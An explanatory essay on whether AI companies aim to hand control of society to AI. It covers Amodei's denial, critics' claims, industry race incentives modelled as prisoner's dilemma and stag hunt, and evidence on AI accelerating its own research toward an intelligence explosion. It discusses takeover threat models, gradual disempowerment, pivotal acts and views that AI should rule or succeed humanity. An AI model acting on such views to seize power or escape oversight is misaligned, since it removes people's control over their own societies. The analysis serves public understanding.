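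Anthropic's CEO argues against government by AI by comparing it to autocracy. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he conceded a centralised authority might decide more efficiently than a democracy, but said that speed would not justify giving up self-determination. A Chinese account of the post, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), adds that in his view the case against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI. This position is stronger than opposing dangerous AI, because it would also exclude an AI ruler that was competent and kind.

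Amodei then distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete tasks from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks this kind of automation is often desirable and will save many lives, but that companies may need to slow or stop it where it destroys jobs too quickly, or where AI systems develop their own successors with too little human supervision.

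The distinction works well for his examples. A self-driving car goes where its passenger asks, and the city council can ban it. But the distinction works less well when the task is itself part of governing. Suppose a finance ministry asks an AI to write the national budget. The minister receives 4,000 pages, can't check them in the week before the vote, and signs. Legally she has governed, but the AI made nearly all the choices. If the ministries of health, justice and defence do the same, people may lose their influence without anyone deciding to hand over power, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. At a Federal Reserve event in July 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI described a similar danger, in which AI systems become "so ingrained in society" that people have to rely on them without understanding them (The Washington Times, 2025).

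Anthropic is already close to one of the limits that Amodei proposed. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). In early November, according to 凤凰网, the company said it would be unsafe to let Claude build the next frontier model without meaningful human oversight and understanding. That position is compatible with Claude writing most of the code as long as people still understand the code they approve, which becomes harder to ensure as the amount of code grows.

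### Whether to believe him

Connor Williams, who has written critically about handover, disputes the denial. He argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. He also describes handover as a mainstream view in the effective altruism movement, which strongly influences AI safety research and Anthropic in particular.

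The point about surroundings is the weakest of these, since people often work among believers without sharing the belief. The statements of other leaders matter more, because Amodei's post gives his own view, and a company's course also depends on the people around its chief executive. Still, a colleague's opinion that AI ought to take charge wouldn't show that the company planned it without further evidence, such as a budget or a board decision.

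The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post did not address his previous remarks on the subject, which helps Williams somewhat. Amodei could defend most of those remarks with his own distinction, because medicine and driving are tasks. The passage on distributing resources is harder to defend this way, and his denial would have been more convincing if he had said whether he still finds that economy acceptable.

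Mowshowitz believes the denial because, as far as he and the AI model Opus can tell, it matches everything Amodei has said in public. Opus is not an independent source, since Anthropic makes it. The closest thing to a counterexample Mowshowitz could find was the 2023 slide. His argument has some force, because a view Amodei had invented to calm investors would probably conflict with what he wrote years earlier. But it covers only public statements, and a chief executive who privately favoured handover would have had good reason to keep quiet about it all along.

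Other critics think that Anthropic's conduct matters more than Amodei's opinions. In the pseudonymous critique *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers that the company will race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to use its lead for alignment research, and then complete the intelligence explosion and gamble on a "pivotal act". That term usually means one decisive action that ends the danger from everyone else's AI. If CA23 is right, Anthropic plans to gain enormous power, but not necessarily to make an AI the ruler. People at the company might direct the act and keep control afterwards, which would create a singleton headed by humans.

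In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) questions Amodei's appeal to democracy. In a February interview, Amodei suggested that representative governments could contribute to Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave, but said he wouldn't do this yet because legislatures are so slow. In September he told CBS that he favoured "some kind of joint governance" by elected governments, which would take years. Yet Lovely points out that Amodei has written that powerful AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Lovely also objects that no public ever voted to build it.

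This last objection is more about the power of companies than the power of machines, and Amodei could accept all of it and still oppose an AI ruler. The problem of timing is more relevant here, because if the technology takes one year and democratic control takes five, someone or something else will make the decisions during the four years in between.

On balance, the evidence supports taking Amodei at his word that he does not want AI to govern. It also suggests that he wants AI to decide a great deal and has not explained at what point that would become governing.

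### The "silent consensus"

Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks most people in the industry are resigned instead. In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, he described a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. OpenAI published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), on 18 November, with a note that the views were his own.

Ball argued that insiders agree on this future because they share "the intuition that it is inevitable", whether or not they think it is good. They reason that AI will exceed human intelligence and therefore run companies and governments better than people can, so institutions will give it the work. Ball told the audience that he despised this consensus. The Harvard Crimson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* that he thinks people who hold this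 view have misjudged the speed of change. He argued that if somebody had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. But he admitted that he might be wrong, and said that many foundations of liberalism may have to go if companies run entirely by AI start to beat those run by people.

Ball's description is a knowledgeable insider's impression, and he cites no survey in the lecture as reported. Jan Leike, a prominent alignment researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, "denies and disavows" the silent consensus, in Mowshowitz's summary. Others may still hold the view, but Leike is the kind of person Ball was describing, so his rejection shows that the consensus is not complete.

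Other insiders talk much as Ball says they do. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon wrote that "it is easy to be against handoff in principle", but that organisations end up hastening the machine future and giving more of themselves to it, whatever their original goal. The AI company employee who told Ruxandra Teslo to expect an AI god also said that nobody could now stop superintelligence. He expects and accepts an AI ruler, which he prefers to extinction but not to people staying in charge. Teslo has also said that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own.

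Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, wants people to keep control, and he proposes using AI to monitor other AI so that they can. But he thinks that on the present path people will fail at this and quickly lose control.

### How many people favour handover

Williams reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and that support is even higher inside the AI companies. It would be alarming if a third of the people working on AI safety wanted AI to rule, so the source of the estimate matters.

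Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she wrote her essay, and in that time she had often heard people call rule by a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes. She also drew on published work, including an essay by Scott Alexander and *AI 2040*, a proposal by well-known members of the AI safety community that she considers the most concrete account of a handover. This evidence is enough to show that the view isn't rare and that serious people defend it, but not to tell 35% from 15% or 60%. A newcomer to a city meets an unrepresentative group of people and is most likely to remember those with startling opinions.

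"Supports" is also ambiguous in a count like this. The employee who is resigned to an AI ruler might count as a supporter because he sees no alternative, or as an opponent because he would prefer one. A survey that asked separately whether people expect, accept or prefer an AI ruler would probably produce three very different percentages. Until someone runs one, the estimate is best read as a warning that support is substantial.

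### Musk and the view that AI should succeed humanity

Musk has come closer than the head of any other large AI company to predicting an AI ruler. He has said for more than a decade that when superintelligence arrives, people will become "like pet Labradors". A pet may be comfortable and well loved, but its owners make the important decisions about its life.

Musk has also called the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that loads the operating system when a computer is switched on and is then no longer needed, so the comparison implies that humanity's role is to start up superintelligence. Teslo concludes that Musk, who first took an interest in AI to oppose such ideas in Google's co-founder Larry Page, has come to accept them. That seems a fair reading, but he also backs technology that would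 link human brains to computers so that people keep an advantage, and he would have little reason to do so if he were content to see them replaced. His remarks support the claim that he expects people to lose control and largely accepts it, but they don't show that xAI plans to bring it about.

Successionism is the view that AI should replace humanity. Teslo thinks the best account of it is "The Silicon Man", an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis, in which "man evolved to mine the silicon" and human extinction becomes a kind of calling. Teslo has overheard people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place, but she doesn't think the position is popular. Unlike handoverists, who want an AI to look after people indefinitely, successionists don't mind if nobody is left. Successionism is therefore poor evidence that anyone is trying to build a government,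 though it is a good reason to ask what purpose a developer's leaders think people serve.

### What rivals gain from the accusation

Executives at Anthropic's competitors have publicly taken the opposite side, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and that he found it hard to imagine people controlling unrestrained recursive self-improvement. Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future and, at the *New York Times*' DealBook Summit in November, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

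The "top AI executives" in the Axios report had commercial reasons to raise the subject when they did. A rival that persuades customers and politicians that Anthropic wants machines to rule may win contracts and friendlier laws. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public the week before the report. On 16 November, days before the sale, a post on X by the venture capitalist Bill Gurley brought the word "handoverism" to a much larger audience, according to Parekh. By the day of the report, the shares had fallen below their first-day price, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks "top AI executives" mostly means OpenAI, which often takes this line.

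Some AI leaders also worry that talk of turning decisions over to AI will feed a public backlash against the whole industry. In a sign that it might, Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, a possible presidential candidate, said that God gave dominion over the Earth to people, "not to robots, not to agents".

Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He wrote that they repeat slogans about human control while selling products that automate work just as his do. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, himself a rival, agreed with him on this. Amodei has an obvious motive too, since the head of a newly listed company could hardly admit to favouring something as unpopular as AI governing people. These motives are reasons to check both sides' claims, but they don't make the claims false.

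Amodei seems to be right about the products. OpenAI says it is building an automated AI researcher, and Wang's warning about recursive self-improvement applies to that project as much as to anything at Anthropic. If Anthropic's rivals meant to keep people in control in a way that Anthropic does not, they could show it by limiting what they automate or by letting outsiders verify that people can still overrule their systems. Castro also finds that the executives may differ less in practice than in what they say.

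Mowshowitz thinks no AI company has a real alternative to handover. He believes most of them know it is deeply unwanted but have no better idea of how people could live alongside superintelligence, and hope to work something out later with the help of wiser AIs. Every plan he knows of is a handover or something at least as bad, except not building superintelligence at all. If he is right, a company whose leaders all sincerely oppose an AI ruler could still produce one.

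## Why do companies build systems their own leaders call dangerous?

Companies build systems their leaders call dangerous because AI brings in a lot of money, each company expects a rival to go ahead if it stops, and many of the people involved believe AI could transform human life. Companies mostly give the last reason in their mission statements, but money and competition help explain how companies whose leaders oppose an AI ruler could still end up building one.

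Some insiders think the danger is extreme. According to Duncan's essay *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the odds that AI kills everyone within a decade above one in ten. Most engineers would stop work on a bridge they thought that likely to collapse.

### Money

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). In November the company raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to CBS News's *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Estimates of the company's value ranged from about $1 trillion, in The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026), to more than $1.4 trillion, in Milwaukee Sun's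 *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. OpenAI's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $40 billion by August, about twice the rate at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026).

The companies also spend more than they earn. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion (Stan, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, 2026). Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. Investors who value such companies at a trillion dollars are paying mostly for what they expect future systems to earn.

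Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power, with $70 billion of it due before September 2027. At the third quarter's rate, the total is about 13 years of revenue, and the first $70 billion is about one year. If Anthropic stopped improving its models for a year while its rivals carried on, it would probably lose customers and still have to pay many of these bills.

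Outside investors could not simply order Anthropic's founders to go faster. The co-founders hold 50.1% of the shareholder votes through a single special share, and the law requires the company to weigh its mission alongside profit. But investors could refuse to provide more money, and some have an unusual interest in growth. According to the Milwaukee Sun, Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion and also supply the computers it runs on, so they can profit both when it grows and when it buys more computing power.

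Money does not fully explain the goal. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, years before chatbots could earn billions. A company that wanted only profit might be content to sell programming tools, which drove much of Anthropic's growth in 2026, without pursuing superintelligence. But that would be difficult if a competitor's more capable model could take all its customers.

### Rivalry between companies and states

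A company has a strong reason to hurry if it expects the leading AI developer to win everything. In a pitch deck quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

The reasoning depends on AI systems doing AI research. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its rival when its models take over the research and make it ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has done another thirty months' worth of work at the old pace. The gap then keeps growing, unless the leader runs short of something that faster thinking can't supply, such as chips or electricity.

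So far, no company has escaped the competition in this way. Anthropic's sales growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 amid fierce competition from OpenAI and cheaper models, many of them Chinese. It may be too early to judge the prediction, but investors took it as a reason to fund faster development.

Company leaders reason similarly about countries. Amodei has written that AI companies in democracies must have better models than China's "if we want to prevail", and that democracies might turn a temporary lead into a durable one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that a lead of only months could be decisive. He proposed that the United States wait until it was clearly winning, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference if it gave up the race.

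This plan works only if China does nothing desperate as it loses, and Aschenbrenner admits that China might attempt sabotage. The plan also assumes that the winner can control what it has built. Amadori and colleagues identify this assumption as the main difference between the dominance and extinction doctrines.

### The race as a two-player game

Game theory shows how two companies could both build something that neither wants to exist. Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to build superintelligence without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what each outcome is worth to them, with A's payoff first. The numbers are invented.

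| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B holds back, company A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by building. If B builds, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by building. So A does better by building, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both companies build and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

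Now suppose both companies come to think that building alone is dangerous to the builder, perhaps because nobody knows how to control the system. Building alone is now worth 2 instead of 4. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and only 2 by building. Holding back together is now stable, because neither company would gain by building alone.

A race is still possible, because if B builds, A prefers 1 to 0 and builds too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. The result depends on trust. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* to A on average, and building is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. A does better by holding back when *p* is more than one half.

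The more A fears a win by B, the more confident A must be that B will hold back before A does the same. Suppose A thinks a world run by B's superintelligence would be a disaster, worth −5 to A instead of 0. Holding back is then worth 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*), and A should hold back only if *p* is more than 6/7, or about 86%. An American company that expects a Chinese victory to mean permanent tyranny might therefore build even if it thinks China will probably hold back.

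The companies' beliefs about danger therefore decide which game they are playing, and the game changes only if both believe the danger is real. If A still believes that building alone has a payoff of 4 while B believes it has a payoff of 2, A will build whatever B does. B can foresee this and will also build, since it would then get 1 instead of 0. One confident company can be enough to start a race that a more worried company would have preferred to avoid.

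Public statements make it hard to tell which game the leaders think they are in. When Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with Amodei in September 2026 that the industry should slow down, they may have meant that they would hold back if the others did. But in a prisoner's dilemma, each company would also have a reason to praise restraint while planning to build, because it gains when its rival holds back. Outsiders would learn more from seeing a company give something up in a way its rivals can check.

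Real companies also make this choice many times, and there are more than two of them. Repetition usually makes cooperation easier, because if a company breaks a promise this year, its rivals may refuse to cooperate next year. But that threat won't deter a company that expects to win so completely that the competition ends.

### "Better us than them"

Many of the people who worry most about AI are helping to build it. They argue that if someone is going to build superintelligence anyway, it would be safer if the first to do so took the danger seriously. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its focus, and the company is now the best-known example of this strategy.

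The argument is reasonable if superintelligence is coming regardless, if the careful company is in fact more careful, and if its entry doesn't make the others speed up. The last condition looks the weakest. OpenAI's founders also meant to be the responsible ones. Some of their colleagues then left to found Anthropic, and Sutskever later left to found Safe Superintelligence, so each attempt to put safer people in the lead added another competitor. At most one company can be the safest, but if several believe they are and should therefore lead, they will all speed up.

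A lead would also help only if the careful company knew what to do with it. In September 2026 Hubinger said Anthropic had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Anthropic could reply that a company at the frontier has the best chance of finding a plan, because it can study the most capable models before anyone else. That is true, but the same argument could justify staying in the race indefinitely.

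James O'Sullivan, who lectures in English and digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks this reasoning has produced "a race to the bottom of responsibility". In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema magazine, he writes that every company can justify going faster by pointing to someone less careful, such as a Chinese developer, a company that gives its models away, or an unknown group that might make the next breakthrough. Companies can always use this excuse because none of them can prove that such a rival doesn't exist.

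### The dream of a transformed future

In the video Anthropic showed investors before its share sale, Amodei said that AI done right could bring "an age of miracles". A sales video is weak evidence of what anyone believes, but many AI researchers seem to hope for something like this, and that hope may lead them to accept risks that others would refuse.

Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, gave a hostile account of this hope in a 2024 paper. They coined "TESCREAL" from the initials of seven movements, which Brennan explains in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings. Extropians and cosmists want to settle space and create new kinds of minds. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists, a community founded by Yudkowsky, try to reason better. Effective altruists try to do as much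 good as possible, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century", as *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute DAIR, puts it. Part of their evidence is that twentieth-century eugenicists first developed transhumanism, as Jaiswal explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025). They also find that the TESCREAL movements share members, a preoccupation with IQ and an expectation of either paradise or doom. They name billionaires such as Musk and Altman among the supporters, and argue that tens of billions of dollars from this group paid for much of the work towards AGI.

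Gebru and Torres also raise a practical objection, separate from this history, that nobody can write a complete test for a machine that is supposed to do everything. A hospital, by contrast, can test a program that reads X-rays by giving it X-rays. They conclude that a system without a defined purpose is unsafe by design, and that companies avoid responsibility for present harms by calling themselves guardians against future ones.

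Brennan agrees that the label identifies ideas that many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing, such as the belief that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. But Brennan objects that Gebru and Torres group together people who oppose each other. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it is letting sick children die. Many effective altruists also worry about AI but are not transhumanists.

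This objection seriously weakens TESCREAL as an explanation of why companies build these systems. If the same ideas lead Yudkowsky to demand a halt and Andreessen to demand speed, something else must determine which position a person takes. TESCREAL is also an Anglo-American tradition, so it explains little about the Chinese companies pursuing AGI. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone working towards AGI holds these views. Their thesis is more convincing as an explanation of why so many clever people in California came to see building a godlike machine as a sensible ambition.

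### Whether the warnings are a sales pitch

O'Sullivan thinks companies are motivated mostly by profit and power. Investors may forgive a company's losses if they believe it is about to make humanity's last invention. If governments find that invention terrifying, they will want advice from the people who understand it, who are also the people selling it. And if people believe it is inevitable, they will see no need to ask whether to build it. O'Sullivan thinks such claims also draw attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose every movement an algorithm tracks.

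O'Sullivan's best evidence is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board tried to dismiss Altman because it doubted his candour. Staff threatened to leave in large numbers, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire them. Within days Altman was back and the board members who had opposed him were leaving. The episode shows that a board set up to put the mission first could not do so when its main investor and its own staff opposed it. O'Sullivan goes further and concludes that "it was never about saving humanity", but that doesn't follow, since some employees may have thought Altman was the best person to save humanity.

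A warning about AI can benefit the person who gives it and still be sincere, or even correct. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) suggests that the AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may also kill everyone. It makes sense to check whether the danger is real even when the people warning of it stand to gain.

The warnings also have consequences that a company seeking light regulation would not want. After one of them went viral in September 2026, more than two dozen members of Congress said that something had to be done. (A large company might welcome rules that hurt smaller rivals more, so this doesn't settle the matter.)

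### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Within two days the post had more than 115 million views. Musk called the post a "psy-op", or psychological manipulation.

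Anyone can post a warning, so the shares Coxon gave up by resigning are better evidence of sincerity than the post itself. Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon left after four, as Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026). Two more months would have taken Coxon to early November, shortly before the company went public. The shares closed 17% above their offer price on the first day, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, so the resignation did not remove every financial interest in AI, but it is hard to see how Coxon could profit from this warning by leaving at that moment.

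The case proves less about the people who stayed. Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree", but saying so did him little harm, and his company's record share sale followed ten weeks later. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan is more persuasive, because few employers would want a senior researcher to say that just before a share sale. There is also evidence of sincere fear outside the companies. Duncan, a critic of the rationalist community, describes a winter ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025, attended by many employees of AI organisations, where the organiser's voice broke as he told nearly five hundred people that he didn't think they were going to make it. The scene supports Gebru and Torres's comparison with religion, but it doesn't look like marketing.

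Sincere people can be wrong about the danger. Coxon cited a chance of more than 10% that AI would kill everyone within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but said nobody really knew how to make a sensible one.

Coxon blamed the race more than greed or ideology. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he thought OpenAI and Anthropic were more focused on beating each other than on acting responsibly. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought his colleagues' fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive, and that it helped them justify continuing. If he is right, companies may be racing partly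 because they underestimate the chance that their rivals would agree to stop.

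## Could an AI become powerful enough to rule?

An AI could probably become powerful enough to rule, but this would take several steps, and the evidence is much better for the early ones than for the later ones. AI would have to reach the level of human experts and then speed up AI research. One system or developer would have to gain a lead that no rival could close, and then use that lead to take control of the world. By late 2026 AI had passed expert level in parts of mathematics and programming and was speeding up research at leading companies, but no developer had a decisive lead.

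An argument with several steps is easy to overrate. If each of these four steps had a 70% chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all four would be only 24%. But an AI could also come to rule in other ways. For example, a parliament could vote an AI into office even if it had no lead over anyone.

### Reaching expert level

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. METR found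 that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Another year at that rate would increase the longest horizon tenfold, to about seven working weeks.

A horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean an AI can do any job that takes a person 27 hours. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, most of the tasks involve software, and they come with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. The human testers are also new to each task, so they work more slowly than an employee who knows the project. Performance also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks near that length and never solved another third.

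The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same is true of the new result of 27 hours, the true figure could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early progress was therefore less impressive than it looked, but this does not apply to progress on longer tasks.

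AI does much worse on ordinary work inside the companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. The extrapolation for September implied that the best models would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 26.7 hours. For real work, Naam estimated about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. Naam discusses the objection that part of this gap may come from tasks nobody could have done. If more than a fifth of the requests in a company's records are impossible, no system can succeed at 80% of them. But a gap of more than a hundredfold is too large to ignore, and a lot of work depends on things nobody wrote down, as people find when they start a new job.

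AI has gone furthest in mathematics, where it has solved problems that no human expert had managed to solve. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and the company published a computer-checked version of the proof. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been unproven since 1859.

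A computer can often check answers in mathematics and programming, but not in government. Developers can therefore have a model practise mathematics and programming millions of times and reward it when it is right. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of ability, and those three mostly cover programming and mathematics. Models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

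It may take ten years to see whether a pension reform worked, and economists may still disagree about it then. So an AI trained on problems with checkable answers could be brilliant at designing weapons but mediocre at designing pensions. That weakness is a good reason not to want it to govern, but it might not prevent the AI from taking power.

### Speeding up AI research

Claude's share of the code at Anthropic rose from more than 80% in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026) to more than 90% in September. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Neither figure shows that research is going eight times faster, because a programmer can ship a lot of code that doesn't improve any model, and someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running.

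METR tried to measure the effect on progress itself, with unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. It found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Anthropic said the removed material could help its competitors. That may be true, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement for one of the most important numbers in the debate.

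In September, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex tasks in inference coding (writing the software that runs a trained model). eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's researchers also had much more computing power, so it is hard to tell how many of their extra experiments were due to the agents.

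The recent fall in pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, is another sign of acceleration. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. AI may have caused this, but the faster fall also fits the argument in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, so two years of ordinary human research and delayed growth in computing power arrived at once. Broader indices of capability show no such acceleration, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing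 the frontier* that loss also leaves out what a model learns in its second stage of training, where developers teach it to solve problems and write code.

### Whether the speed-up would feed itself

Research that goes twice as fast is useful but not explosive. For an intelligence explosion, each improvement must make the next one come sooner. A simple model from the economics of research shows when this happens. Let *A* stand for AI ability, and suppose that AI does the research, so that research effort grows in step with *A*. The percentage by which *A* grows each month is then proportional to

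*A*^(λ−β)

λ is the return to research effort. Doubling effort multiplies the pace of improvement by 2^λ, which is usually less than two because researchers duplicate one another's work. β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of ability leaves fewer easy improvements, which divides the pace by 2^β.

Suppose λ is 0.9 and β is 0.4. When ability doubles, the extra effort multiplies the pace by 1.87 and the harder ideas divide it by 1.32, so the pace rises by a factor of 1.41. The next doubling therefore takes 0.71 times as long as the last. If λ is smaller than β, progress continues but slows. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes a year.

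| λ − β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 31 |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| −0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 | 87 |

In the top row, each doubling takes 0.707 times as long as the last, so an infinite number of doublings would take only 12 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. The formula then gives infinite ability, which is impossible, so something it omits would have to run out first. In the bottom row, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last, so there is no explosion.

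Computing power is one of the things that could run out. An AI that thinks of a thousand improvements still needs it to test which ones work. If experiments matter as much as thinking and the supply of computing power stays fixed, a doubling of research labour counts for only half as much, and the exponent falls from λ − β to λ/2 − β. With the same numbers as before, the exponent is 0.05 instead of 0.5, and the runaway point moves from 41 months away to about 29 years. Assuming a fixed supply is too pessimistic, because developers buy more chips every year, but those chips come from factories that take years to build.

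Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses similar assumptions to work backwards from METR's finding. Cotra estimates that if progress at Anthropic has doubled, AI may be letting researchers work as though they were about ten times faster, with limited computing power and harder ideas keeping progress from rising as much. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times. If the acceleration keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

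Some experiments can't go faster. If a project spends a quarter of its time waiting for training runs to finish, even infinitely fast thinking would make it only four times as fast. The need for data can also limit speed. A model can generate its own practice problems in mathematics, because it can check the answers, but it can't learn how voters respond to a tax until there has been an election.

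Nobody knows the real value of λ − β. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks. One year at double speed is also too short to determine the value, since the top and bottom rows of the table are the same for the first twelve months.

### Newport's denial

The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport argues that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot create superintelligence because nobody knows how to. He thinks the field is "many, many key technical innovations away", if such machines are possible at all, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he dismisses recursive self-improvement as a trope from the 1960s that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details.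 He expects more hacking incidents rather than a catastrophe.

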